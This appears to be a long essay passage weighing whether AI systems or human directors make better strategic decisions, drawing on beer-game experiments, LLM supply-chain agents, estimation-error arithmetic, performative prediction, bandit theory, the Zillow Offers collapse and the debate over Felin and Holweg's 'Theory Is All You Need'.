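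People shown one list of behaviours that lead to success and another of behaviours that lead to failure readily recognise which is which. Yet about 90 per cent of them behave as the failure list describes when they are put in charge of a simulation. Dörner and his colleagues explained this by people's needs for certainty and competence. People explore and look for information while both needs are reasonably well met. Surprises and failures make people feel less certain and less competent, so they may stop exploring when they most need to.

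The 90 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often real managers fail. Grisogono was interested in tasks so hard that most people fail them, and a different simulation would give a different figure. Real managers also have colleagues, advisers and years of practice in one industry.

### Whether better mental models help

Gary and Wood tested the link between understanding and results more directly in *Mental Models, Decision Rules, and Performance Heterogeneity* (2011). They had MBA students manage a simulated firm launching a new product, and measured how well the students understood the relationships in that market. Students with more accurate mental models used better decision rules and performed better. Understanding a few key principles was enough, even without an accurate picture of the whole business.

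Gary and Wood did not assign accurate mental models at random, so part of the link may reflect ability or effort. But the result fits the beer game, where a player could avoid most of the damage by remembering a single quantity. It also suggests that AI should not be compared with people in general. A director who understands the main delays and reactions in an industry may do far better than the average participant in these experiments, but the board has to find out whether it has such a director.

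### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language model agents. They compared the results with those of 12 student teams at Georgia Tech that had played under the same conditions. The paper cites earlier studies in which managers and students got similar results. The student teams spent an average of $3,207 over 20 weeks, excluding one team that spent $208,920.

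The table shows the agents' average costs over the same 20 weeks. In the last column, the agents also learned the current week's customer demand and could not exceed a fixed budget.

| Model | Cost with no help | Cost with demand data and a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,063 |
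| Qwen | $728 | $652 |

The best result is 80 per cent below the student average. In 2025 the same researchers had reported savings of up to 67 per cent in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*. Oddly, the lowest costs came from a very small model, which Long and colleagues call Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B in the results table.

A few bad teams raised the average student cost, however, so comparing the agents with that average overstates their advantage. The median team of the 11 spent only $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick spent without help. The best team spent $696, and only Qwen with extra help beat that. The agents easily outperformed a typical bad team, but a good student team spent about as little as the best agents.

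The agents were also unstable. Long and colleagues ran each 25-week set-up 30 times with the same customer demand. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. The standard deviation of costs was 45 per cent of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 26 per cent for Qwen. Orders varied little between runs at the retailer but much more at the factory, and the differences grew from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip, and it appeared even when customers bought four cases every week.

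People's results vary too. By the same measure, the costs of the 11 student teams in the 20-week game varied by 93 per cent of their average, excluding the team that spent $208,920. But that variation was between different people, and a firm can learn a manager's habits. After a good result in a single test of an AI system, a firm may get a much worse one from the identical system next time.

The researchers tried a common remedy, asking the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and using the most frequent answer, but the swings remained. They concluded that the model had no sound ordering policy. It overreacted to backlogs and neglected beer on order, the same mistake Sterman's players made.

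Other changes helped a good deal:

- A budget that stopped agents from placing panic orders cut costs by between 3 and 41 per cent, depending on the model. In Qwen's 25-week games, a spending limit also cut the cost of the worst run by 45 per cent.
- Telling the agents the current week's customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped GPT-4o mini further, but made the more advanced models do worse than they did with current demand alone.
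- Training Qwen on simulated games, with rewards for low costs, brought its 25-week average down from $1,585 to $952 and its worst run from $2,847 to $1,353. This worked when all four stages trained one shared model. When each stage trained its own model on its own costs, the results were worse than with no training.

Surprisingly, information about beer on order often made the agents' swings worse. The agents may have lacked a sensible way to use it, which would fit with the fact that training helped.

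Rewording the instructions had mixed effects. Long and colleagues say that it made a negligible difference to the more advanced models, but in their own figures GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22 per cent and Qwen's by 70 per cent after the change. Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more success with GPT-4o in *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, where structured questioning reduced its costs and made its orders steadier, especially at the distributor and the factory.

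An agent's performance also depends on how people combine the model with other software. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of organising an agent's reasoning. The agents played only the retailer, while fixed formulas ran the other stages. Having several copies of the model discuss the decision gave the lowest costs of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1.

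Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may perform better. The results still show that a language model can have the same gaps as human mental models, and that training can largely close such a gap in a game with known rules. Qwen could replay that game many times, which is not possible with a strategic decision.

### The case for simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that leaving things out is often a strength. In his view, a rule that ignores most of the information can predict better than a complex model when the future is uncertain and there are few past cases to learn from.

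Shops want to know which past customers will buy again. In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim compared a statistical model for predicting this with a rule of thumb that managers already used, which treats customers as lost if they haven't bought anything for a certain number of months. At a clothing retailer, the rule classified 83 per cent of customers correctly and the model 75 per cent.

The best-known case comes from investment. Finance theory provides formulas for the ideal mix of assets, based on estimates of their average returns, their risks and how they move together. The crude alternative is to put the same amount into each. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 optimising models against this equal split, using seven sets of market data. None was consistently better. They calculated that the standard optimising model would need about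 250 years of monthly data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

### Why estimation error favours crude models

The formulas are correct, but the numbers that go into them are poor estimates. A prediction can miss because the model is too simple, which statisticians call bias, or because the model has picked up accidents in the data, which they call variance. On average, and leaving aside the luck of the year to come,

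squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose an investor holds many shares whose true average returns differ with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. In any single year, a share's return also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the investor predicts each share's true average from its own record over *n* years, the squared error averages 20²/*n*, which is 40 with ten years of data. If the investor instead assumes that every share has the same true average, and knows the average across all of them, the squared error averages 2², or 4. This assumption is wrong about nearly every share, but seldom by much. The separate estimates become more accurate only after 100 years, and only if the true averages stay the same throughout.

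An optimising model makes matters worse because it puts the most money into the shares with the highest estimates, which tend to be the ones that were lucky.

The best method in this example uses both sources. With ten years of data, it gives about 9 per cent of the weight to a share's own record and the rest to the common average, which lowers the squared error from 4 to about 3.6. A sophisticated method can therefore beat the crude one, but only slightly, and only if it gives little weight to the detail. Kritzman, Page and Turkington made a related objection to the equal-split result in 2010, arguing that optimisation had done badly because it relied on estimates from short samples, and that it beat the equal split once they used longer records or simply plausible assumptions.

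The same reasoning explains why simplicity helped investors but hurt beer game players. Investors leave out something that nobody can measure well, so they lose little detail and gain a lot of stability. The players left out the beer they had on order, an amount they knew exactly because they had written it down. Ignoring a known quantity makes a model more biased without making it more stable. The rule that did ten times better in Sterman's benchmark was as simple as the one the players used.

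An experienced director with a simple rule may well beat an elaborate model in a new market where data are scarce, which is a partial defence of human judgement. But once people know the rule, software can apply it too, and more consistently. When Sterman simulated the beer game with each player replaced by a rule fitted to that player's own decisions, costs fell by about 5 per cent because orders no longer changed erratically from week to week. Choosing a suitable rule for a new situation is harder, and the people in Dörner's experiments were not good at it.

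More data and detail help an AI system only where they bear on the decision. A language model can write forty pages on why one country is better than another, and most of the differences may be noise. A simple fixed rule has also beaten language models at running a simulated company. With fairly little effort, a board can guard against being misled by irrelevant detail by working out what a one-line rule would have recommended and asking both the director and the AI system to explain any departure from it.

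## Learning from the past when the environment changes

An investor with a hundred years of records can estimate a share's average return quite well, provided that the average stayed the same throughout. All learning from experience depends on some such assumption, because past cases are useful only if future ones resemble them. In machine learning, the usual assumption is that old and new cases come from the same probability distribution. A manager assumes much the same thing when expecting customers to respond to a price cut as they did last time.

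Critics of delegation argue that this assumption fails in business, so an AI system's data are misleading. How misleading they are depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

A bank that lends to small shops might learn from thousands of past loans how to use a shop's accounts to predict whether the shop will repay.

A shift in inputs means that the bank gets different applicants, but each type of shop repays as often as before. For example, the bank might open a branch in a university town and get applications from many new cafés. If it has lent to few cafés, its predictions may get worse, but what it learned from those loans still holds, and it can give them more weight.

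When the relation between actions and results changes, the same loan to the same type of shop turns out differently. For example, if a large shopping centre opens outside the town, shops with healthy accounts start to fail, and the old records make them look safer than they are.

The bank can also cause the change itself. If it charges more interest to shops it expects to fail, the higher payments will cause some of them to fail.

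The bank can spot new types of applicant immediately from their forms. But unless somebody anticipates the effect of the shopping centre, the bank learns only after loans have gone bad that healthy accounts no longer predict repayment.

### When the decision causes the change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not rely on the statistical models of the time to predict the effects of a new policy, because those models described how people had behaved under the old one. This is the Lucas critique. In past data, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting inflation rise. But once people expect higher inflation, workers ask for higher wages, firms raise prices in advance, and the extra jobs disappear.

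Shops face the same problem on a small scale. After one surprise sale, a shop's records show that customers rushed in to buy. If the shop then holds a sale every month, customers learn to wait for the next one. The records were accurate, but they described customers who did not expect a sale.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues put a related problem into mathematical form. They called it performative prediction: when people act on a prediction, they change the outcome that it was about. Suppose that 5 per cent of the bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to cause another half a point of defaults. If *p* is the predicted default rate in per cent, then

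actual default rate = 5 + 0.5*p*.

The bank trains its model on loans made at its lowest interest rate, so the model predicts a default rate of 5 per cent. The bank sets its interest rates accordingly, and 7.5 per cent of borrowers default. After retraining on these results, the model predicts 7.5 per cent, but 8.75 per cent default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 10 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains this as predictions matching the results of acting on them. The model now looks perfect, although the bank's own interest rates cause half of the defaults. If each extra percentage point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of defaults, retraining would keep raising the predictions.

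Accuracy is therefore a weak test of a model that influences what it predicts. Suppose depositors trust an analyst so completely that any probability the analyst gives for a run on their bank becomes the true one. If the analyst forecasts 50 per cent, a run will happen half the time, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. It also has the largest average squared error of any forecast the analyst could give, while forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent would always be right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can pass demanding calibration tests on outcomes it has shaped and still have the highest possible error.

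*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention, much like eBay switching off its advertisements. Strategic decisions are nearly always interventions too. A chain that opens fifty stores abroad is trying to change where people shop, and its rivals will respond. Because the chain enters the country only once, it can't retrain its model over repeated rounds until the predictions settle, as the bank could with its loans.

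*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to looking for a stable point and argues that institutions should be continuously involved with the systems they use. This approach suits loans, where a bank can adjust as it goes, better than it suits strategic decisions.

### How much old data to use

Old data can make estimates worse even when nobody causes the change. Suppose a firm estimates current demand by averaging its last *w* measurements. Demand rises by 1 unit each period, and the measurements contain random noise with a standard deviation of 10 units.

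Averaging reduces the noise, which contributes 10²/*w* to the squared error. But the measurements are on average about *w*/2 periods old, so the estimate is about *w*/2 units too low. Adding the square of that gives

squared error ≈ 100/*w* + (*w*/2)².

| Measurements averaged | Error from noise | Error from old data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 100.25 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 2.25 | 35.6 |
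| 6 | 16.7 | 9 | 25.7 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 36 | 44.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,501 |

The error is smallest when the firm averages about six measurements. A firm that averages 20 does slightly worse than one that uses only the latest figure, and a firm that averages 100 does about 25 times worse. If demand rises ten times more slowly, the best number of measurements increases only from about 6 to about 27.

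Now suppose someone at the firm knows that demand rises in a straight line, but not how fast. Fitting a line to *n* measurements gives a squared error of roughly 400/*n*, or about 4 with 100 measurements, which is far better than any average can do. The old data become valuable again because they help estimate how steep the line is. Someone who also knows the rate of increase can correct every old measurement for it and reduce the error to about 1.

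Knowing how the environment changes can therefore make up for a lack of recent data, but it carries a risk if the trend reverses. If demand starts to fall by 1 unit a period, a forecaster who keeps extending the old line will be 10 units too high after five periods. The firm that averages six measurements knows nothing about trends, but its error after the turn stays within about 3 units, apart from noise.

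Software can fit both lines and averages, so the example counts against any decision-maker, human or machine, whose main qualification is a long record. Thirty years in the trade are very valuable to a director who understands how the trade has been changing, but may be a handicap to one who simply averages over them.

### A limit on what anyone can learn

A firm choosing among several options has a further difficulty because it sees only the results of the one it picks. Mathematicians study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, a model based on a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In each period, the decision-maker picks one of *K* actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Trying an action that looks worse risks a lower reward, but it may reveal that the action has improved.

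Regret is the expected total reward from always choosing the action that is currently best, minus the decision-maker's expected total reward. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) defines minimax regret as the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how this limit depends on change. They add up, over all *T* periods, the largest change in any action's average reward from one period to the next, and call the permitted total the variation budget, *V*. The environment may spend the budget gradually or in a few shocks. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret grows as

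(*KV*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

The formula can be roughly derived by assuming that the decision-maker forgets everything and starts again every *D* periods. In each stretch, the decision-maker loses about √(*KD*) in reward while learning which of *K* actions is best. There are *T*/*D* stretches, so the total loss from learning is about *T*√(*K*/*D*). Knowledge also goes out of date within each stretch, which adds a loss of about *VD* across all stretches. Starting again more often increases the first loss and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest, up to a constant factor, when the two are equal, and solving for *D* gives the formula. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi obtained a near-optimal policy similarly, by repeatedly restarting a method designed for an opponent who chooses the rewards.

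With four actions and a total change of 2, the formula, leaving out the constant, gives an average regret of 0.2 per period over 1,000 periods and 0.1 over 8,000. Experience still helps, but the decision-maker needs eight times as much to halve the average regret.

The result is very different if *V* grows in proportion to *T*, meaning that the environment keeps changing at the same rate. If the total change over 8,000 periods is 16 instead of 2, the average regret is the same as after 1,000 periods, and it stays at 0.2 however long the decision-maker continues. Under the rough argument, the decision-maker in this example starts again every 100 periods.

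This limit applies to both people and machines because it depends on the information available, not on who processes it. Neither a faster computer nor intuition lowers it, unless the intuition draws on something other than past rewards. The limit also assumes the worst pattern of change that the budget allows. A decision-maker who knows that demand is seasonal, or who can watch a competitor try the alternative, can do better. People or machines would have an advantage if they had better access to that kind of knowledge.

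### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States and publishes an automatic valuation, the Zestimate, for over 100 million homes. In 2018 it began using its models to buy homes directly from their owners through a business called Zillow Offers, which renovated and resold them.

An owner who liked the Zestimate could ask for an offer. A pricing expert then adjusted the figure, and further models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, without the expert.

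Zillow Group (2021) told investors that the business depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. The company had tested its ability to do this on historical data and in simulations, and aimed to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even on each home. It then faced the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and the fastest rise in prices on record. Before interest, Zillow made 5.76 per cent per home in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. On a $400,000 house, that is a gain of about $23,000 in the second quarter and a loss of $20,000 to $28,000 in the fourth.

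The unusually high profit also came partly from a forecasting error, because prices had risen faster than the models predicted. In September 2021 Zillow's chief operating officer acknowledged that rising prices explained a good part of the improvement, but said some of it would last.

The market was already slowing. Sales of homes under $250,000 were level with the previous year in May but down 23 per cent by September (Fortune, 2021). Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In November, Zillow Group announced it was closing the business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021, up from $320 million in 2020 (Zillow Group, 2022).

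Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the forecasts, which had been too high at some times and too low at others. He said the company could have attributed the losses to rare events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to assume such events would not happen again.

Investors who sued the company give a different account, which the US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). They say that early in 2021 the models underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low and it missed its purchasing targets. Managers responded with "Project Ketchup", a drive to catch up with competitors. From about June to August they raised offers by an average of 4 to 8 per cent above what the algorithm and the pricing analysts indicated. To save money, Zillow also asked contractors to renovate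 more houses for less. Many refused, and unsold houses piled up. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) adds their allegation that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, which Zillow publicly attributed to better pricing models and strong demand.

These are allegations. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, which tracks the case.

If the investors' claims are true, the managers' policy could account for most of the loss. If the models had been exactly right and the business had otherwise broken even, adding 4 to 8 per cent to every offer would have made it lose about 4 to 8 per cent per home, close to the loss Zillow expected. But if the models' estimates had still been too low by that much, the extra would have done no harm. Both accounts can also be partly right. According to the investors, the managers saw that the models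 had recently been too cautious and corrected for it just as the market turned, which means the managers were also learning from past conditions that no longer held.

A third explanation is that sellers took advantage of the algorithm's mistakes. Mind Matters (2021) argued that they could do this because homeowners know things about their houses that an algorithm can't. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and the algorithm values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. Its valuations are right on average, but if the owners know what their houses are worth, only the second owner will sell. Zillow would then overpay by $20,000 for every house it bought. A test on past sales would not reveal the problem, because those sellers were not choosing whether to accept Zillow's offer. Barton said that only about 10 per cent of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, so this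 kind of selection could have been strong. But selection explains a steady loss better than a sudden swing, since owners also knew their houses well in the profitable spring.

People made the strategic decisions in Zillow's home-buying business, which is often cited as a case of AI failing at strategy. They chose to enter the business, set a target of 5,000 homes a month and eventually closed it. The algorithm priced one house at a time, with thousands of cases to learn from and results within months. Those are much better conditions for learning than a board has when it decides whether to enter a market.

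### Language models that adapt within a task

A defender of delegation can object that this describes an older kind of AI. Zillow's models had to learn from new sales before they could reflect a changed market. A language model can read about the change and use that information immediately, although its training ended months earlier. For example, it can take a newly announced tax into account before there are any results to learn from.

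*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models also notice a change they are not told about. In one of its tasks, an agent sets prices for 100 periods. After each period it sees the quantity it sold and its profit, but it never sees the formula that determines demand. Customers' price sensitivity changes each period, either by a constant amount or in a regular wave. Each period starts a new chat, so the agent has to look up past results and read its own notes. Its score is its profit over the last 50 periods as a share of the profit from perfect pricing.

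Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025. In the easiest version, with one product, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely anticipated the changing conditions in 10 of 12 runs and priced almost perfectly. GPT-5 came second and adapted far less well. Its notes were mostly about trying out nearby prices, while Gemini's contained estimates of the drift rate and of the position in the cycle. This is much like the difference between averaging recent data and fitting a line. (The notes may not reveal how a model really chose its prices, but in this case the prices fit them.)

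GPT-5 had the best score of all eight models, 90.5 out of 100, in the hardest version of a task matching workers to jobs, where conditions stayed the same, so it was not weak in general. Good results in a stable environment therefore don't guarantee that a model will adapt to a changing one.

Newer models did better on every task. In the hardest version of the pricing task, with ten products, scores rose by an average of 18 percentage points with each later year of release. They rose by 41 and 50 points a year in the two tasks with fixed conditions, but the tasks were scored differently, so the rates are hard to compare. Models released since November 2025 may well adapt better than any of these.

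At least one model learned a new pattern without retraining, so AI can sometimes adapt when past patterns no longer hold. But the new pattern was regular and held throughout the test. The test also left out the kind of change that Lucas described, because no rival responded to the agent's prices and those prices did not affect how customers behaved later. The score compares models with perfect pricing, so it doesn't show whether a human manager would have adapted faster. People can misread demand too, as most players of the beer game did.

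Invented markets have one clear advantage as tests because a model can't have read how they turned out, whereas it may know how past events in real markets ended.

The agents in EconEvals saw the result of each of their 100 pricing decisions one period later, which is far more feedback than a board gets on its strategic decisions. A model advising a board, like a human director, would have to recognise change mainly from news, customers' complaints and rivals' announcements.

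## Prediction from data and reasoning from a causal theory

Even a model that adapts quickly to a changing market learns from results, and an untried strategy has no results to learn from. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI therefore can't replace human strategists when the future is uncertain. They defend the claim that people can reason without relying on past data, and much of the case against delegation depends on that claim.

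Felin and Holweg note that by early 2024, the largest training sets for language models contained about 13 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), which would take a person more than 164,000 years to read. A model learns from this text which words tend to occur together and uses those patterns to predict the next word. In their view, its answers reflect whatever the text states most often, so they are true only when true claims are common in the text.

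They illustrate this with an imaginary language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written by then. It would reject Galileo's view that the earth circles the sun, because centuries of books put the earth at the centre. It would be more likely to endorse astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

Felin and Holweg next assume that a valuable new strategy rests on a belief that existing data do not support, a gap they call a data-belief asymmetry. If the data already supported that belief, competitors with the same data could find the strategy too. Psychologists usually treat such gaps as errors, for example when people look only for evidence that confirms what they already think. Felin and Holweg reply that some of these beliefs turn out to be correct when later evidence arrives.

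Finally, people can act on such a belief. They work out what would cause it to come true, then run experiments to produce the missing data. Felin and Holweg find nothing in a language model that could do the same. They would leave routine decisions to AI and rare, uncertain ones to people, though they accept that future systems might imitate this causal reasoning.

### The Wright brothers and powered flight

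Their main example is the invention of the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte found that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly. Turkeys took off with difficulty, and ostriches couldn't fly. He concluded that a machine heavy enough to carry a person would never fly, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued much the same in 1901. The physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had no faith in the idea.

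Practical experience seemed to confirm this. The German gliding pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, and in 1903 Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in front of a large crowd. The *New York Times* estimated that powered flight would take another one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about nine weeks after Langley's failure. Wilbur Wright had joked in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

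The Wrights studied why each attempt at flight had failed, while other people counted the failures. They obtained Lilienthal's records from the Smithsonian Institution. They also watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had considered only their weight. They decided that a flying machine needed lift, propulsion and steering, and treated these as separate problems.

To solve the problem of lift, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and measured how small wings of different shapes and sizes behaved at different angles. This was cheaper and safer than testing full-sized aircraft. Lilienthal had tested only one wing shape, and their figures differed from his. They also chose their test site methodically, asking the US Weather Bureau for somewhere with steady wind, open space, soft sand and privacy, and settled on Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

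The story is good evidence that experiments can overturn a pattern in old data. It is weaker evidence that the experimenter needs an unsupported belief. Suppose a firm gives a new product only a 2 per cent chance of working. A launch costs 10 million and brings in 100 million if the product works, so launching it straight away loses 8 million on average. But if a trial costing 200,000 reveals whether the product works, the firm can launch only when it does, and the average result in millions is

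0.02 × (100 − 10) − 0.2 = 1.6.

So a firm that expects the product to fail should still run the trial, and software can do this calculation as well as a person. But conviction may matter in practice, because few people would spend years on something they expected to fail. Someone also has to think of the product and a cheap way to test it before anyone can do the calculation.

*Strategy Science* published a debate about these questions in 2026, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*. In it, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School points out that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research. Much of what they needed was in print by 1900. A model trained on that text would still have had to rely more on Lilienthal's measurements than on the many predictions of failure.

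### Pearl's ladder of causation

LeConte observed which animals flew, while the Wrights changed a wing and measured what happened. These are on different rungs of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. The lowest rung is association, or what tends to go with what. The middle rung is intervention, or what happens if someone changes something. The top rung is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently, such as whether Lilienthal would have survived with better steering.

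The special issue's introductory essay, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, uses the example of a delivery company whose customers order more when they have coupons. Suppose it has 100 regular and 100 occasional customers, and sends coupons to 80 of the regulars and 20 of the occasional customers. In a given week, 90 per cent of regulars order with or without a coupon. Among occasional customers, 30 per cent order with a coupon and 20 per cent without.

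The company's records show that 78 per cent of customers with coupons ordered and 34 per cent of those without. This is an association, and it makes coupons look extremely effective. The effect of an intervention is much smaller. Pearl writes do(coupon) for actually giving everyone a coupon, regardless of who would normally get one:

P(order | do(coupon)) = 60%

P(order | do(no coupon)) = 55%

Coupons therefore raise orders by 5 percentage points, not 44. Like eBay's advertising, the coupons had mainly reached people who would have ordered anyway.

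One counterfactual question is whether an occasional customer who received a coupon and ordered would have ordered without it. Assuming that coupons never put anyone off ordering, the 20 per cent who would order without one are all among the 30 per cent who order with one, so the probability is two thirds. No experiment can confirm this for a single customer, so the answer depends on that assumption.

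Without such assumptions, data from one rung generally isn't enough to answer questions on the next. Predicting the next word is a task on the lowest rung, which seems to support Felin and Holweg, but the text that models learn from includes reports of experiments. A model can therefore learn the results, as a manager does by reading the reports. A language model agent with access to the coupon system could also run the trial itself.

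### Four levels of strategic reasoning

*Can AI Do Strategy?* adapts Pearl's ladder to business by dividing strategic reasoning into four levels. The table gives a sample question for each level and the roles the essay proposes for AI and people.

| Level | Business question | Role of AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | How many warehouse staff will we need if demand keeps growing? | Forecasts demand and estimates the uncertainty | Choose what to forecast and how to respond |
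| 2. Intervention | How much will sales rise if we spend more on marketing? | Estimates the effect and helps run experiments | Set goals, check assumptions and weigh trade-offs |
| 3. Extrapolation | What would happen if we entered a country with different regulations? | Finds similar cases elsewhere and explores what they imply | Judge whether those cases are comparable and limit the risk |
| 4. A new causal model | What kind of company could supply discount stores in small towns cheaply? | Combines ideas and tests their assumptions | Define the problem, judge the answer and commit the money |

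The last question refers to Sam Walton's creation of Walmart, one of the essay's examples. The roles are a proposed division of the work, based partly on what AI could do when the essay appeared.

Level 3 differs from Pearl's top rung, which concerns counterfactuals about a particular past case, such as the customer with the coupon. A question about entering a new country concerns a future intervention, and is hard because the evidence comes from other places. A model could therefore do well on a test of Pearl's counterfactuals and still give poor answers about the new country.

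A study for the special issue provides some evidence on level 3. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared how well people and eight language models found analogies for business problems. People often missed useful analogies but rarely chose bad ones. The models missed few useful analogies but suggested many coherent ones that didn't fit the problem. This supports using AI to find comparable cases and people to screen them, at least with the models in that study.

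### Uncertainty that prediction can't remove

Felin and Holweg object to how AI learns. David Townsend and colleagues, in *Are the Futures Computable?* (2025), focus instead on the world AI has to predict. They argue that better prediction can't remove Knightian uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes or their probabilities are unknown, and they trace this uncertainty to four sources.

One source of uncertainty is ignorance, since decision-makers don't know everything relevant. Another is practical indeterminism, which means that small events can change the result in ways nobody could realistically compute. A third is agentic novelty, which means that people invent things nobody had anticipated. A fourth is competitive recursion, in which firms respond to one another's predictions and may all rush into the same market. For example, ten developers might all build in response to the same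 office shortage.

AI can reduce ignorance by reading more than any person could, but it may make competitive recursion worse if many firms use the same models. Felin and Holweg similarly argue that if all firms have the same prediction tools, they are likely to adopt similar strategies.

In the *Strategy Science* debate, Felipe Csaszar, who co-wrote the introductory essay *Can AI Do Strategy?*, compares growing access to AI with growing access to the internet in 1995. Amazon and Google used the internet better than others and built lasting advantages. The comparison suggests that companies can follow different strategies with the same tool, but it doesn't show that the tool could have chosen the right one.

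Townsend and colleagues give a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have computed the future, but human strategists face the same four sources of uncertainty.

### How often contrarian theories succeed

Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose the Wright brothers as their example with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. Langley also believed in powered flight. He had studied aerodynamics for years and had flown unmanned models, but his full-sized aircraft failed in the same year that the Wrights succeeded. A contrarian belief backed by a theory and experiments was therefore not enough to succeed.

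A board has the same difficulty with a director who is convinced that the market is wrong. If one such theory in fifty is right, the director's conviction is poor evidence that this one is, unless people are noticeably more convinced when their theories are correct. Felin and Holweg show that somebody has to explore unlikely ideas, but their argument does little to help a single firm choose one.

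Felin has since cited more systematic evidence in the *Strategy Science* debate, a 2025 study of venture capitalists by Bonelli. It found that those who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in startups that resembled earlier successes. They predicted familiar outcomes better, but were less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare major successes. This is evidence that prediction from past data can miss new ideas. However, the investors used predictive tools to choose among startups, which is different from asking a language model to invent or test a theory.

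Felin also cites a 2025 study by Gius, which found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a startup's success. He takes this as evidence against averaging opinions, which AI systems often do. But software can measure disagreement, so an AI system could look for startups that divide the judges.

### Whether AI can propose and test new ideas

Language models can do more than repeat the consensus. In *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), a reply on his personal website, Rosco Hunter asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious. The model answered that the table isn't. When Hunter told it to act as a creative scientist who develops theories for unexpected phenomena, it suggested that consciousness might arise from the quantum states of the table's particles.

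This shows that a model can produce an unorthodox idea on request, but not that it can recognise a good one. Felin makes this objection to the view that AI innovates by combining existing ideas. There are vastly more possible combinations than anyone could try, and most are useless. He argues that strategists use a theory to pick out the ones worth trying, while a model follows patterns in old text.

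Hunter also argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model can learn to predict these actions the way it predicts words. He accepts that a model can't generate new knowledge about its surroundings unless it can act on them. Language model agents can now write and run programs, which removes this obstacle for experiments inside a computer. To experiment on customers, an agent would still need a budget and permission from the firm.

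Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, compared AI with people more directly. They started with 309 applications to a European startup accelerator and removed unsuitable plans. They then randomly picked five plans that the accelerator had accepted and five that it had rejected, and used GPT-3.5 to create a version of each. The AI versions attracted at least as much interest from investors as the entrepreneurs' plans that the accelerator had accepted.

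In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues asked a language model to evaluate business plans from a startup competition. Its evaluations correlated positively with those of experienced investors.

These are impressive results for models from 2024 or earlier, but they don't settle the dispute. Investors' interest is a prediction of success, and investors often predict badly. A model that repeats conventional wisdom fluently might well write plans that investors like and judge other people's plans as investors do. To find out whether the model's strategies were good, researchers would have to follow many real companies for years. Ten pairs of plans are also too few to show how often a model would come up with a rare idea like Walton's.

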